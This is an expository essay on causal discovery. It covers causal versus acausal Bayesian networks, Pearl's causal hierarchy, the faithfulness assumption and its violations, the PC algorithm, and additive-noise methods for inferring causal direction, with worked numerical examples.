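Heckerman calls a network acausal if it represents only conditional independences. The hypothesis behind such a network is only that the long-run frequencies satisfy those independences. The networks X → Y → Z and X ← Y ← Z then represent the same hypothesis, so it is inconsistent to score them differently.

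*Learning Bayesian Networks* (Heckerman, Geiger and Chickering, 2013, first presented in 1994) describes a score that passes this test. It treats the user's prior knowledge as a set of imaginary cases, the same set for every graph. The paper's two-variable example has twelve: three where x and y are both true, three with only x true, two with only y true and four with neither. For a real case in which both are true, x → y gives a probability of 6/12 × 3/6 = 1/4, and y → x gives 5/12 × 3/5, which is also 1/4.

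An older method that they discuss fails the test. It gives every row of every table a uniform prior, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary case for each value. Suppose x is true in two real cases and y is true only in the first. For x → y, the probability of these data is (1/2 × 2/3) × (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/18. For y → x, it is (1/2 × 1/3) × (1/2 × 1/2) = 1/24. The data have no bearing on the direction, so x → y scores higher, by four to three, only because of the way the prior treats the tables.

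The argument for equal scores does not hold for causal networks, because "x causes y" and "y causes x" are different hypotheses, and normally at most one of them is true. Heckerman makes an exception for variables that are deterministically related, such as the pressure and volume of a gas in a closed system. One can still assume that observational data cannot help distinguish equivalent graphs, which Heckerman calls likelihood equivalence. In their 1995 paper *Learning Bayesian Networks*, Heckerman and Geiger (2013) explain that this property follows from the definition of an acausal network but has to be assumed for a causal one. They found the assumption reasonable in many domains.

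It is less reasonable for someone who knows the subject well. A doctor may be unsure which of two diseases causes the other, but have a definite idea of how each possibility would work, including how strong the effect would be. Data could then fit one causal direction better than the other. Heckerman suggests asking whether one's prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen only non-experimental data.

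Even a single experimental case can favour one hypothesis over the other. Take the twelve imaginary cases again, and suppose someone sets x to true and then finds that y is true. If x causes y, the probability of this result was 3/6. If y causes x, setting x has no effect on y, so the probability was 5/12. The result favours x → y by six to five, whereas observing the same values without setting x favoured neither hypothesis.

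### Seeing, doing and imagining otherwise

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels. Seeing covers what one observation implies about another, such as P(Y | X = x). Doing covers the effects of interventions, such as P(Y | do(X = x)). Imagining covers counterfactual questions about what would have happened if something had been different, given what did happen.

An invented example from Bareinboim and colleagues shows how much the answers can differ. A quarter of the patients with some disease have a natural resistance to it. A drug saves every resistant patient and kills all the others. Without the drug, 70 per cent of resistant patients and 30 per cent of the others survive. Nobody records resistance, but most resistant patients have high blood pressure and none of the others do. Doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients with high blood pressure.

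Among patients who took the drug, 74 per cent survived, compared with 32 per cent of those who didn't. But if everyone took it, only the resistant quarter would survive, whereas 40 per cent would survive if no one took it. The drug looks good in the records because it mostly went to the patients it helps.

Anyone who knows the causal graph can get the right answer from the same records. Prescriptions depend on resistance only through blood pressure, so we can calculate the survival rate of treated patients in each blood-pressure group, then weight each group by its share of the population. About 24 per cent of patients have high blood pressure, and all of those who take the drug survive. Among the other 76 per cent, about 1.6 per cent of those who take it survive. The weighted average is the correct 25 per cent. This method, called adjustment, gives the wrong answer if the doctors also relied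 on a sign of resistance that nobody recorded.

The counterfactual question is whether the drug would have saved the patients who went without it and died. In this model it would have saved about 2 per cent of them. Among untreated patients who survived, it would have killed about 89 per cent. No experiment can check these figures directly, because a patient who died untreated can't go back and take the drug. We calculate them from the functions that determine each patient's outcome. A model with such functions and a distribution for the background factors that feed into them is called a structural causal model.

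Bareinboim and colleagues prove the causal hierarchy theorem, by which the answers at one level almost never determine all the answers at the next. They call the exception a collapse. If models that agree on every counterfactual probability count as one, the loop-free structural causal models for a fixed, finite set of recorded variables, each with finitely many values, form a region in a finite-dimensional space. "Almost never" means that the models where a collapse occurs take up zero volume in that region, so a model picked at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being one of them.

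The "almost" is needed only for the step from doing to imagining. If X is a fair coin flip and Y always copies X, experiments do determine every counterfactual. A set with zero volume can still contain systems that people care about, such as the exact copying devices that engineers build on purpose. The step from seeing to doing has no exceptions. For every model, there is another that gives the same probabilities for all observations but a different result for some intervention.

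If any recorded variables are dependent, the rival can be a model in which a single hidden variable determines all of them and none influences another. If they are all independent, the rival has to contain an influence that doesn't show. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example with a treatment X, a recovery Y and two hidden fair coins. Patients get the treatment when the coins match, and they recover when the first coin shows 1. The treatment would also cure anyone whose coins show 0 and then 1, but such patients never get it, since their coins don't match. In the records, treatment and recovery are independent. Giving the treatment to everyone would raise recovery from 1/2 to 3/4. (Faithfulness, the assumption that no independence is an exact coincidence of numbers, would exclude this model.)

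Similarly, experiments can leave counterfactuals undetermined. Suppose half the patients in each arm of a perfect trial survive. The treatment may do nothing, or half the patients may survive only if treated and the other half only if untreated. A treated patient who died would also have died without treatment in the first case, but would have survived without it in the second.

Causal inference from observation is still possible under the theorem, which allows for every conceivable rival model. Assumptions that exclude enough of these models can let observational data answer a causal question, as the graph did for the drug. Bareinboim and colleagues recount that Pearl once believed probabilities could express all human knowledge, even causality, and changed the direction of his research when he realised they couldn't.

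### Should the interventions be in the graph?

If causal arrows need extra assumptions, a reader should be able to tell whether the person who drew the graph has made them, but plain arrows don't show this. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) argues that directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) only appear to offer a way to draw causal conclusions from independences in observational data. He asks for a clean separation between formal causal language and intuitive causal assumptions.

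Dawid's remedy is to add the interventions to the graph as nodes. He still recommends this in his 2024 survey, where he calls the result an augmented graph. For the pavement, we add a node F, with an arrow to "wet", and give it three settings: leave the pavement alone, make it wet, or make it dry. F is a decision and has no probabilities, so "independent of F" means that a probability is the same at every setting. Heckerman's causal networks contain nearly identical nodes, which he calls set decisions.

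The two candidate graphs become rain → wet ← F and F → wet → rain. In rain → wet ← F, wet is a collider, so rain is independent of F, and the probability of rain is 0.2 whatever anyone does to the pavement. In F → wet → rain, rain depends on F, but not once we know whether the pavement is wet. The probability of rain given a dry pavement is therefore 1/37, whether the pavement is dry because of a tarpaulin or a dry night. The truncated factorisation gave the same answers, but here they follow from the ordinary d-separation test.

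The graphs are also no longer Markov equivalent, because only one has a v-structure. The arrow between rain and wet is no longer reversible, since wet has a parent that rain lacks. But a decision node does not fix the direction of every arrow. If F is added to the five-variable pavement network, the link between season and rain can still point either way.

Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, replies that this is backwards, because one needs causal knowledge to know how F relates to the other variables. He imagines an unrecorded variable U that influences both X and Y, while X also influences Y. Every pair of variables is joined by an arrow, so the graph implies no independences. If we add a decision node for X, it is independent of U. If we reverse the three original arrows, the graph of U, X and Y still implies no independences, but the decision node is now independent of Y and not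 of U. The probabilities don't determine which of these independences to assume, so the person drawing the graph must already know which way the arrows go.

Pearl used such nodes himself in 1993 but soon dropped them as clutter. He argues that if the plain graph already holds the causal information, one may as well read it from there. He also thinks people find arrows easier to check than lists of independences. He reports that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation, he still can't look at a list of four independence statements and be sure it's complete. But he never doubts whether a graph represents what he knows, for example that roosters don't cause the sunrise. He draws an arrow from X to Y when Y "listens to" X, meaning that Y is a function of X and other things. This lets him say that the moon causes tides without imagining anyone moving the moon. Whether causation can be defined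 without interventions is a separate philosophical question.

Pearl also objects that Dawid's framework excludes counterfactuals and so gives up the third level. It can't address whether a drug caused a particular patient's death, for example. But he accepts that the decision nodes do everything his own notation does for predicting the effects of actions. *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Richardson and Robins, 2023) narrows the gap further. It reformulates Dawid's theory in an essentially equivalent form and shows that the reformulated theory corresponds exactly to a type of diagram based on potential outcomes, the values a variable would take under different treatments.

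Pearl's example is a good argument that decision nodes can't create causal knowledge, but it also supports Dawid's warning. The original graph and its reversal make the same statements about probability, so the causal information must have come from the person who drew the arrows. Someone given a graph without being told how it was made can't tell whether it contains that information. Dawid's notation is better for such a reader, while Pearl's is probably easier for an expert who is writing down knowledge for the first time.

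The table compares the types of graph, with a structural causal model as the most demanding.

| Type of graph | What its author claims | What one can predict with it | What can test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acausal Bayesian network | Conditional independences | What one observation implies about another | Observational data |
| Causal Bayesian network | Also modular mechanisms and no omitted common causes | The effect of any intervention, using observational data | Observational data for the independences, experiments for the effects |
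| Causal graph with double-headed arrows | Modular mechanisms, with hidden common causes only where drawn | The effects of some interventions | The same, though fewer independences are available to check |
| Augmented graph | Independences that include the decision nodes | The effects of the decisions shown | Comparing data from different settings of the decision nodes |
| Causal graph with a function for every variable | How each variable responds to its parents and to background factors | Counterfactuals as well as effects | Experiments, which usually leave some counterfactuals undecided |

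## When do patterns of independence reveal the direction of cause?

Dependence is symmetric, so we can't tell which way the arrow between two variables points from their dependence alone. A third variable sometimes lets us determine the direction, if we assume that the independences in the data reflect the causal graph and aren't coincidences.

### Colliders and outside causes

In Davis's table, rain and the sprinkler are independent overall but dependent once we know whether the pavement is wet. A chain or a fork through "wet" would generally produce the opposite pattern, so both arrows must point into "wet". The arrow from "wet" to "slippery" is then fixed too, because reversing it would create new v-structures. Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, use a graph of this shape as their standard example of a structure that we can identify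 completely from observation.

A known outside cause can also reveal the direction of cause. Suppose E influences X, nothing else in the system influences E, and E can affect Y only through X. If X causes Y, the graph is the chain E → X → Y, and E should correlate with Y. If Y causes X, X is a collider, and E and Y are independent. For example, a street cleaner who washes the pavement on randomly chosen nights is an outside cause of wetness. Those nights are no rainier than others, but the pavement is more slippery, so wetness causes slipperiness but doesn't cause rain. The cleaner resembles one of Dawid's decision nodes, but the cleaner's visits have a probability and needn't fully determine whether the pavement is wet.

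Stern and Eva (2025) point out in *Causal Direction in Causal Bayes Nets* that the two inferences aren't equally safe. The Markov condition alone rules out Y → X if E and Y are dependent, but it doesn't rule out X → Y if they are independent, because an arrow permits dependence without requiring it.

The signal can also be weak. When all three are yes-or-no variables, the chain gives

P(y | e) − P(y | not e) = [P(x | e) − P(x | not e)] × [P(y | x) − P(y | not x)]

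Correlations multiply in the same way, so two correlations of 0.2 produce a correlation of only 0.04 between E and Y. The standard error of a correlation near zero is about 1/√n for n cases. It therefore takes about 100 cases for a correlation of 0.2 to be two standard errors from zero, and about 2,500 for a correlation of 0.04.

### Searching for a graph

Around 1990, two groups turned this reasoning into general search procedures. Verma and Pearl called theirs Inductive Causation. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, describe several, of which the PC algorithm became the best known. If there are no hidden common causes, the steps are:

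1. Link every pair of variables that no set of other variables makes independent.
2. Wherever A and B are both linked to C but not to each other, check whether C was in the set that made A and B independent. If it wasn't, draw both arrows into C.
3. Direct any other link that can point only one way, as in Verma and Pearl's completed pattern.

With thirty variables, each pair has about 268 million possible sets to check in the first step. The PC algorithm starts with every pair linked and tries the smallest sets first, removing a link as soon as it finds a set that makes the pair independent.

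In Davis's table, the first step removes three of the six possible links and leaves rain – wet, sprinkler – wet and wet – slippery. The second step adds arrowheads pointing from rain and sprinkler to wet, and the third adds one pointing from wet to slippery. If nobody had recorded rain, the same procedure would leave sprinkler – wet – slippery with no arrowheads. *Pearls of Causality #8* (2021) explains that Inductive Causation can identify a graph only up to Markov equivalence.

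The key premise is faithfulness, which Pearl calls stability. It means that every independence in the distribution follows from the graph, not from an exact coincidence of numbers. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, sums up the Markov condition as "no correlation without causation" and faithfulness as "no causation without correlation". Without faithfulness, an independence would not justify removing a link. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes faithfulness as the usual foundation for methods that test independences and for traditional methods that score graphs.

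The standard defence of assuming faithfulness is that violations require an unlikely balance. Cosma Shalizi's *Graphical Causal Models* (2012) compares this balance to an elaborate conspiracy among the conditional distributions, which almost any change to one of them would destroy. If we draw a graph's parameters at random from a smooth distribution, the probability of an unfaithful result is typically zero.

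This defence assumes that some directed acyclic graph generated the data. Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, note that four variables can have 18,300 patterns of conditional independence, and that directed acyclic graphs can faithfully represent fewer than 1,000 of them. They also note that many statisticians rely on faithfulness without naming it, for example when they drop a variable from a causal study because its regression coefficient is small.

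### Do the data favour the network with fewer parameters?

Readers of Davis's post argued about whether the sprinkler data leave the choice of network open. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the rain-first network needs eight parameters and the wet-first network needs nine. Both fit the data equally well, so the rain-first network, with fewer parameters, compresses the data better, which is a reason to prefer it before anyone intervenes.

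This argument has a standard Bayesian form. With n cases, each superfluous parameter divides a network's score by roughly √n. Davis imagines an archive covering 140,000 days, so the rain-first network would score about 370 times higher. The simpler network doesn't always score higher, though. If it omits an arrow that represents a real dependence, the penalty is much larger because it grows exponentially with the number of cases.

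One critic replied with the camping relabelling, under which the wet-first network looks causal although the parameter count still favours the other one. But the numbers in Davis's table make the camping story hard to believe. Among campers, 97 per cent of those who don't swim are tired, against 29 per cent of those who do, so swimming would have to be remarkably refreshing. It would also have to offset exactly the tiredness that comes from camping:

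| | Tired campers | Tired non-campers | All tired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of swimmers | 24.5% | 0.5% | 25% |
| Share of non-swimmers | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25% |

Wentworth has the stronger argument. Real records of camping trips would almost certainly show that swimming and tiredness are dependent, and the eight-parameter network would then lose the comparison. The relabelling shows that the other graph could produce the same numbers, but only through a coincidence that the faithfulness assumption rules out.

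The critic's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose someone camps every 4 July at a site with no lake. The date then correlates with camping but hardly with swimming, as one would expect if swimming caused camping. More data of the same kind would strengthen the wrong conclusion. Correcting it would require data on something that affects swimming but not camping, which perhaps nobody has recorded. Wentworth proposes modelling many variables at once. This should help against a single misleading variable, but not against an unrecorded cause that affects nearly everything, as social status might in a study of lead exposure and children's IQ.

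Wentworth's argument also depends on the sprinkler in Davis's example running regardless of the weather. If people leave it off when it rains, the causal graph needs an arrow from rain to sprinkler. The graph then has four arrows and nine parameters, and is Markov equivalent to the wet-first network. Equivalent graphs over discrete variables have equal parameter counts, so the argument gives no reason to prefer either one, even though the wet-first network has an arrow from wet pavements to rain.

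Wentworth accepts that the argument relies on a weak causal assumption, that parameters are unlikely to take exactly the values that would hide the real structure. He makes an exception for agentic systems under selection pressure, where we might expect such values.

### When effects cancel

A well-known example from Hesslow (1976), retold in *When Dependence Disappears*, concerns contraceptive pills and thrombosis. The pill raises the risk of thrombosis directly, but also lowers it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. Suppose the effects are linear, with invented coefficients of 0.4 from pill to thrombosis, −0.5 from pill to pregnancy and 0.8 from pregnancy to thrombosis. The total association between pill and thrombosis is then

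0.4 + (−0.5 × 0.8) = 0

The pill and thrombosis are uncorrelated, though both correlate with pregnancy, and they become dependent once pregnancy is known. This is the pattern a collider produces, so a search procedure would return pill → pregnancy ← thrombosis. That graph omits the pill's direct effect on thrombosis and wrongly shows thrombosis as a cause of pregnancy.

Spirtes and colleagues consider such cases rare because exactly balanced parameter values have zero volume among all possible values. The philosopher Holly Andersen objected in 2013 that they treat the values as spread evenly over their ranges. Many biological and ecological systems have mechanisms that maintain an equilibrium, so their parameters are disproportionately likely to lie near the balance point.

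A thermostat goes further, because it destroys the correlation whatever its exact settings. Kennaway simulates a simple controller of this kind. The output, which we can think of as heating, changes at a rate proportional to the gap between the target and the room's temperature. The temperature is the sum of the heating and an outside disturbance, such as the weather. Over a run of 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

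| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Heating and room temperature | yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and room temperature | yes | 0.043 |
| Disturbance and heating | no, only through room temperature | −0.999 |

Kennaway treats correlations below about 0.05 here as indistinguishable from zero. The variables that are directly linked therefore have correlations near zero, while disturbance and heating, which have no direct link, are almost perfectly correlated. The PC algorithm would remove both links to the room's temperature, keep the one between disturbance and heating, and conclude that the heating doesn't affect the temperature. A better thermostat would make the problem worse, because it would hold the temperature steadier whatever the weather.

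A thermostat has a feedback loop, so no directed acyclic graph over these three variables describes it. Kennaway examines several attempts to extend causal search to systems with feedback, but finds that their assumptions exclude control systems. A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect in a simpler system without feedback. For example, the current through a capacitor is proportional to the rate at which the voltage changes. Over any period in which the voltage returns to its starting value, current and voltage have zero correlation, even if someone controls the voltage with a dial. If the voltage varies randomly and the readings are far enough apart, even statistical measures more sensitive than correlation fail to detect the connection.

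*When Dependence Disappears* describes another mechanism, from ecology, in which an effect changes sign as the system moves between phases. In its toy example, predators reduce the growth of prey in one phase, and the relationship reverses in the other. If the system spends equal time in each phase, pooled data show almost no dependence. The paper presents this as unfaithfulness without fine-tuning, but equal time in the two phases is itself a kind of fine-tuning. The paper is more convincing in its more modest claim that exact cancellation may be rare in such systems, but near-cancellation can look the same in a finite sample.

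### The dog bite

Stern and Eva challenge the outside-cause test with an example in which no separate effects cancel. They adapt a story from the philosopher Michael McDermott about a terrorist who is deciding whether to press a button that will probably detonate a bomb. A dog may bite her right hand. The bite doesn't affect whether she presses the button, only which hand she uses.

There are three variables. V1 is whether the dog bites, which happens with probability one half. V2 is whether she presses the button and, if so, with which hand. V3 is whether there is an explosion, which can also happen if she doesn't press the button.

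| | Doesn't press | Presses with left hand | Presses with right hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the dog doesn't bite | 3/33 | 10/33 | 20/33 |
| Probability if the dog bites | 3/33 | 20/33 | 10/33 |
| Probability of an explosion | 1/3 | 9/10 | 9/10 |

The causal graph is the chain V1 → V2 → V3, where V1 is the dog bite and V3 is the explosion. The bite correlates with V2, and V2 correlates with the explosion. But the bite and the explosion are independent, because the probability of an explosion is 3/33 × 1/3 + 30/33 × 9/10 = 28/33 whether or not the dog bites. They are also independent given V2.

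Now let V3 be whether the terrorist's superior has ordered her to press the button, and keep all the probabilities the same. She presses it with probability 27/28 if she has orders and 3/5 if she doesn't, and the bite again affects only her choice of hand. The causal graph is now V1 → V2 ← V3. We know the whole distribution and that the bite is an outside cause of V2, but we still can't tell which way the arrow between V2 and V3 points.

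Both graphs violate faithfulness, because the chain doesn't imply that V1 and V3 are independent overall, and the collider doesn't imply that they are independent given V2. Weaker assumptions don't help us choose between the graphs. Both satisfy the minimality condition, which requires only that no arrow can be removed without breaking the Markov condition. They also satisfy the frugality condition, which requires as few arrows as possible, since each has two.

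Counting parameters distinguishes the chain from the collider, but can give the wrong answer. The chain needs 1 + 4 + 3 = 8 parameters and the collider 1 + 1 + 8 = 10. Wentworth's argument would therefore lead us to choose the chain in both stories, and more data would strengthen the case for it even when orders actually cause button-pressing.

The trouble is that V2 combines whether she presses the button with which hand she uses. The bite influences which hand she uses, while the explosion and the orders are connected only to whether she presses the button. The camping trip to a site with no lake is similar, because the date changes the type of trip in a way that makes little difference to swimming.

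Stern and Eva show that looking for an outside cause of V3 as well can fail in the same way. They return to the explosion example and divide V3 into three outcomes: an explosion, no explosion with tomorrow's football match going ahead, and no explosion with the match cancelled. A thunderstorm tomorrow is then an outside cause of V3, but it gives no information about the button, even once V3 is known, so the arrow between V2 and V3 can still point either way.

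They consider three other ways to determine causal direction. One is to assume that causes always precede their effects, so that the order of the variables in time settles the direction. But the direction then comes from time, so one has to give up explaining it through probabilities. The order may also be unknown, and some philosophers dispute that causes must come first.

Another option is to allow only variables with two values. This blocks the example because, by the product formula for a chain, the product can't be zero if V2 has two values and both links are real. However, the restriction excludes quantities such as temperature and dose unless we divide them up, and Stern and Eva think it would need a principled defence. In the story, splitting V2 would also remove the evidence about direction, because the bite isn't an outside cause of whether the terrorist presses the button.

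The third way to avoid this problem is to accept only certain outside causes, such as ideal interventions that fix V2 completely. Stopping the terrorist from pressing the button would lower the probability of an explosion to 1/3 but leave the probability that she had orders at 28/33. But many problems don't allow such an intervention, and Stern and Eva leave open which weaker influences would be enough.

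The example shows that the outside-cause test doesn't always work, but not how often it fails in practice. That depends on how often researchers' variables combine distinctions that matter for different things.

### Near-violations and finite samples

Near-violations of faithfulness would cause errors even if exact violations never occurred. Robins and colleagues give an example of an exact violation in a linear model. Smoking affects disease with a coefficient of 0.72, and an unrecorded common cause affects smoking with a coefficient of 0.9 and disease with −0.8. The correlation between smoking and disease is 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0, so anyone who assumes faithfulness would wrongly conclude that smoking is harmless.

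Changing −0.8 to −0.79 makes the model faithful, but the correlation is only 0.009, and detecting it at two standard errors would take about 50,000 people. With −0.799, it would take about five million. For any sample size, there is a faithful model so close to the balance point that we would likely mistake its weak correlation for independence.

Statisticians express this as the difference between pointwise and uniform consistency. A test is pointwise consistent if, for each possible truth, its chance of error shrinks to zero as the sample grows. It is uniformly consistent if a single sample size can keep the chance of error low for every possible truth, leaving aside effects too small to matter. Robins and colleagues prove that in standard cases, tests of causal effects based on faithfulness can be pointwise consistent but never uniformly consistent. The search procedures would eventually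 be right, but nobody can say in advance how large a sample they need. The problem arises even when all the common causes are recorded, if the time order is unknown.

Kelly and Mayo-Wilson showed, in work that Carnegie Mellon University summarises, that any pointwise consistent method can be forced to reverse an inferred arrow repeatedly as data accumulate.

Zhang and Spirtes restore uniform consistency with a stronger assumption, λ-strong-faithfulness. It requires every correlation to be larger than some threshold λ unless the graph forces it to be zero, including correlations given other variables. Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, tested how often this holds. They generated random linear models with ten variables, each linked to two others on average, and drew the coefficients uniformly at random between −1 and 1.

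| Threshold λ | Cases needed to detect a correlation of this size | Share of models that violate the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 400 | nearly all |
| 0.01 | about 40,000 | about 90% |
| 0.001 | about 4 million | about 70% |

A model counts as a violation if even one of its many correlations is too small, so these figures don't mean that 90 per cent of the inferred arrows would be wrong. But checking only the correlations that matter most to the PC algorithm reduced the share of violations only slightly.

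The shape of the graph strongly affects how many models violate the assumption, because parallel paths give effects more ways to cancel. For ten variables and a threshold of 0.01, the formulas of Uhler and colleagues imply that at least 9 per cent of models violate it if the graph is a tree, in which only one path connects any two variables. This minimum rises to 37 per cent if the links form a single ring, and to over 99.9 per cent if one variable influences eight others that all influence a tenth. Stronger effects make violations much rarer in trees, but hardly any rarer in this last kind of graph.

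These results depend on how Uhler and colleagues drew the coefficients. Violations would be more common if real coefficients cluster near zero and less common if most are large.

Some researchers respond by making the procedures more cautious. *Adjacency-Faithfulness and Conservative Causal Inference* (2012) counts "unfaithful triples", in which the tests give conflicting results about whether the middle variable is a collider. The conservative version of the PC algorithm leaves these triples undirected. *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the $k$-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption* (2015) replaces strong faithfulness with a weaker condition, but the resulting estimator returns "undecidable" more often.

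Much of the difficulty comes from not knowing the order of the variables. Someone who knew that the pill comes before pregnancy and pregnancy before thrombosis could estimate each of the three coefficients directly. By holding pregnancy fixed, they would find the pill's effect of 0.4 on thrombosis, even though the overall correlation between the two is zero.

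## Can the shape of the data reveal direction when independence cannot?

Colliders and outside causes can reveal direction only if there is a third variable. With just two correlated variables, X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, so independence tests can't distinguish them. But other features of the distribution, such as how the spread of one variable changes with the value of the other, can sometimes reveal the direction if we assume something about how causes produce their effects.

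### A tie that more data can't break

Economists, sociologists and psychologists often assume that an effect is a multiple of its cause plus Gaussian noise (random variation that follows a bell curve). Under this assumption, the data fit both causal directions equally well.

Let X be Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

Y = 0.5X + N

where N is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 0.75, independent of X. The variance of Y is 0.5² × 1 + 0.75 = 1. To reverse the model, define M = X − 0.5Y. The covariance of M and Y is 0.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance implies independence. The variance of M is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. We can therefore write

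X = 0.5Y + M

where M is Gaussian noise with variance 0.75, independent of Y. The two models are mirror images, so swapping the columns of a dataset would make no statistical difference. (Solving the first equation for X gives a slope of 2 instead, but the leftover term, −2N, is correlated with Y and so isn't independent noise.) Other slopes and variances reverse in the same way, with different numbers in each direction.

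### How added noise can break the tie

Now let X be 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N, where N is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of X. The joint distribution is:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Y = 2 | Y = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 0 |
| X = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Whatever X is, Y takes one of two neighbouring values with equal probability, so every row has the same shape and changing X only shifts the distribution of Y. The shape of the columns varies, because X has only one possible value when Y is 0 or 3 but two when Y is 1 or 2. No model of the form X = g(Y) + M, with M independent of Y, fits this table, because X would need to have the same spread for every value of Y.

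An ordinary Bayesian network with the arrow Y → X still fits the table perfectly. We can even generate X from Y and independent noise, as long as we don't simply add the noise. Let M be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of Y, and let X be 0 when Y = 0, M when Y = 1, 1 + M when Y = 2, and 2 when Y = 3. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (Mooij, Peters and colleagues, 2014) shows that the same is possible in either direction for any two variables whose joint distribution has a positive density. The evidence against Y → X therefore comes entirely from the assumption that noise is added. If X were really generated from Y in the way described above, anyone who made that assumption would infer the wrong direction.

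To apply the idea to real data, we predict each variable from the other and look at the residuals, the differences between the actual and predicted values. In the example, the best prediction of Y is X + ½, and the residuals are ±½ for every X. The best predictions of X are 0, ½, 1½ and 2 for Y = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the residuals are zero when Y is 0 or 3 and ±½ otherwise. The residuals are uncorrelated with the predictor in both directions, so the test has to detect changes in their spread.

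Mooij and colleagues describe a procedure that chooses the direction in which the residuals depend less on the input. They assume that an additive noise model fits in exactly one direction. If such a model fits in neither direction, the procedure will still usually choose one.

### Which additive models are irreversible?

*Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (Peters, Mooij and colleagues, 2013) collects the main theorems. Shimizu and colleagues reported the linear one in 2006. Suppose Y = φX + N, where φ isn't zero and N is independent of X. A linear model with independent noise then fits in the reverse direction only if X and N are both Gaussian. If either is non-Gaussian, the direction is identifiable, meaning that the joint distribution and the assumptions together determine it.

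The theorem extends to larger graphs with no loops and no hidden common causes. If the noise terms are independent of each other and all non-Gaussian, and every arrow has a nonzero coefficient, the joint distribution determines the whole graph. The theorem doesn't need faithfulness. In the contraceptive pill example, where the direct and indirect effects on thrombosis cancel exactly, the distribution would still determine the right graph if the noise were non-Gaussian.

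In 2009, Hoyer and colleagues proved a similar result for curved relationships. If Y = f(X) + N, with N independent of X, then usually no additive noise model fits in the reverse direction. The exceptions must satisfy a differential equation that links f, the distribution of X and the distribution of N. For almost any f and noise distribution, the distributions of X that satisfy it lie within a three-dimensional space, while the space of all continuous distributions has infinitely many dimensions. If X and N are both Gaussian, a reverse model fits only when f is a straight line.

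Zhang and Hyvärinen later sorted the exceptions into five classes. One is the linear Gaussian case, and the others need special distributions related to the exponential. In all five, f always rises or always falls. The causal direction is therefore identifiable, under mild conditions, for a relationship such as Y = X² + N, in which two values of X give the same average Y.

These theorems assume that we know the exact distribution. In a finite sample, a slightly curved relationship with nearly Gaussian noise will look much like the linear Gaussian case, which causes the same kind of problem as near-violations of faithfulness.

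### Causes and mechanisms that carry no information about each other

Additive noise is one way to formalize a more general idea, the principle of independent mechanisms. Under this principle, the distribution of a cause and the mechanism that turns it into an effect carry no information about each other. For example, the altitudes of a country's weather stations depend on where people chose to build them, while the way temperature falls with altitude depends on physics. Moving some stations uphill would change the distribution of altitudes but not the effect of altitude on temperature.

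Suppose that in the example with X + N, someone makes X = 0 more common, so that the values 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The probabilities of Y given X stay the same, but in the reverse direction, both the distribution of Y and the distribution of X given Y change. For instance, the probability that X = 0 when Y = 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

A single dataset can also contain hints of this asymmetry. If Y were the cause in the original table, it would be a coincidence that the two values of Y that completely determine X are each exactly half as likely as either of the other two, making X uniform, whereas no such coincidence is needed if X is the cause.

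One formal version of the principle uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given output. If the cause's distribution contains no information about the mechanism, describing the two separately takes no more space than separately describing the effect's distribution and the reverse mechanism. But this inequality holds only up to an unknown constant, and no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Practical methods therefore use a measurable substitute, such as prediction error or the size of a compressed file, and the theory doesn't guarantee that the substitute will favor the same causal direction.

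The principle is also less plausible for systems that someone has tuned. An engineer who knows how a machine responds may choose its inputs based on that knowledge, and then the distribution of the inputs carries information about the mechanism.

### Trading a guarantee for an error probability

Theorems about additive noise give a guarantee by ruling out every other kind of mechanism. Dhir, Power and van der Wilk (2024), in *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection*, allow almost any mechanism but treat some as more probable than others. They compare two models, X → Y and Y → X, and give each a prior, which is a distribution over possible causes and mechanisms that they choose before seeing the data. They express the principle of independent mechanisms by making the prior separable, meaning that learning the cause's distribution wouldn't change one's beliefs about the mechanism.

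Suppose a yes-or-no cause is true with probability 0.5 or 0.8, and its effect matches it with probability 0.6 or 0.9. If the four combinations are equally likely, the prior is separable from cause to effect but not in the reverse direction. Someone who learns that the effect is true 74 per cent of the time can work out that it matches its cause with probability 0.9, because only 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 gives 0.74.

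Suppose we then observe one case where X is true and Y is false. On average, a cause is true with probability 0.65, and its effect differs from it with probability 0.25. If X is the cause, the probability of this case is 0.65 × 0.25 = 0.1625. If Y is the cause, it is 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875. The case favours X → Y by 13 to 7. By contrast, the priors that Heckerman and colleagues use for acausal networks always give equivalent graphs equal scores.

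Dhir and colleagues prove that even when the two models can represent the same distributions, the models give different probabilities to some datasets if either model's prior stops being separable in the reverse direction. A method that compares only the best fit of each model would score them equally.

If the two directions are equally likely beforehand and the priors are right, the probability of choosing the wrong one is

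½ × (1 − d)

where d is the total variation distance between the models' predictions about datasets. It is 0 if the predictions are identical and 1 if no dataset is possible under both models. With one case in the example, d is 0.075 and the error probability is about 46 per cent. More cases reduce it towards 25 per cent but never below that. Half the time the cause is true with probability 0.5, and then both directions give exactly the same distribution, so we can only guess.

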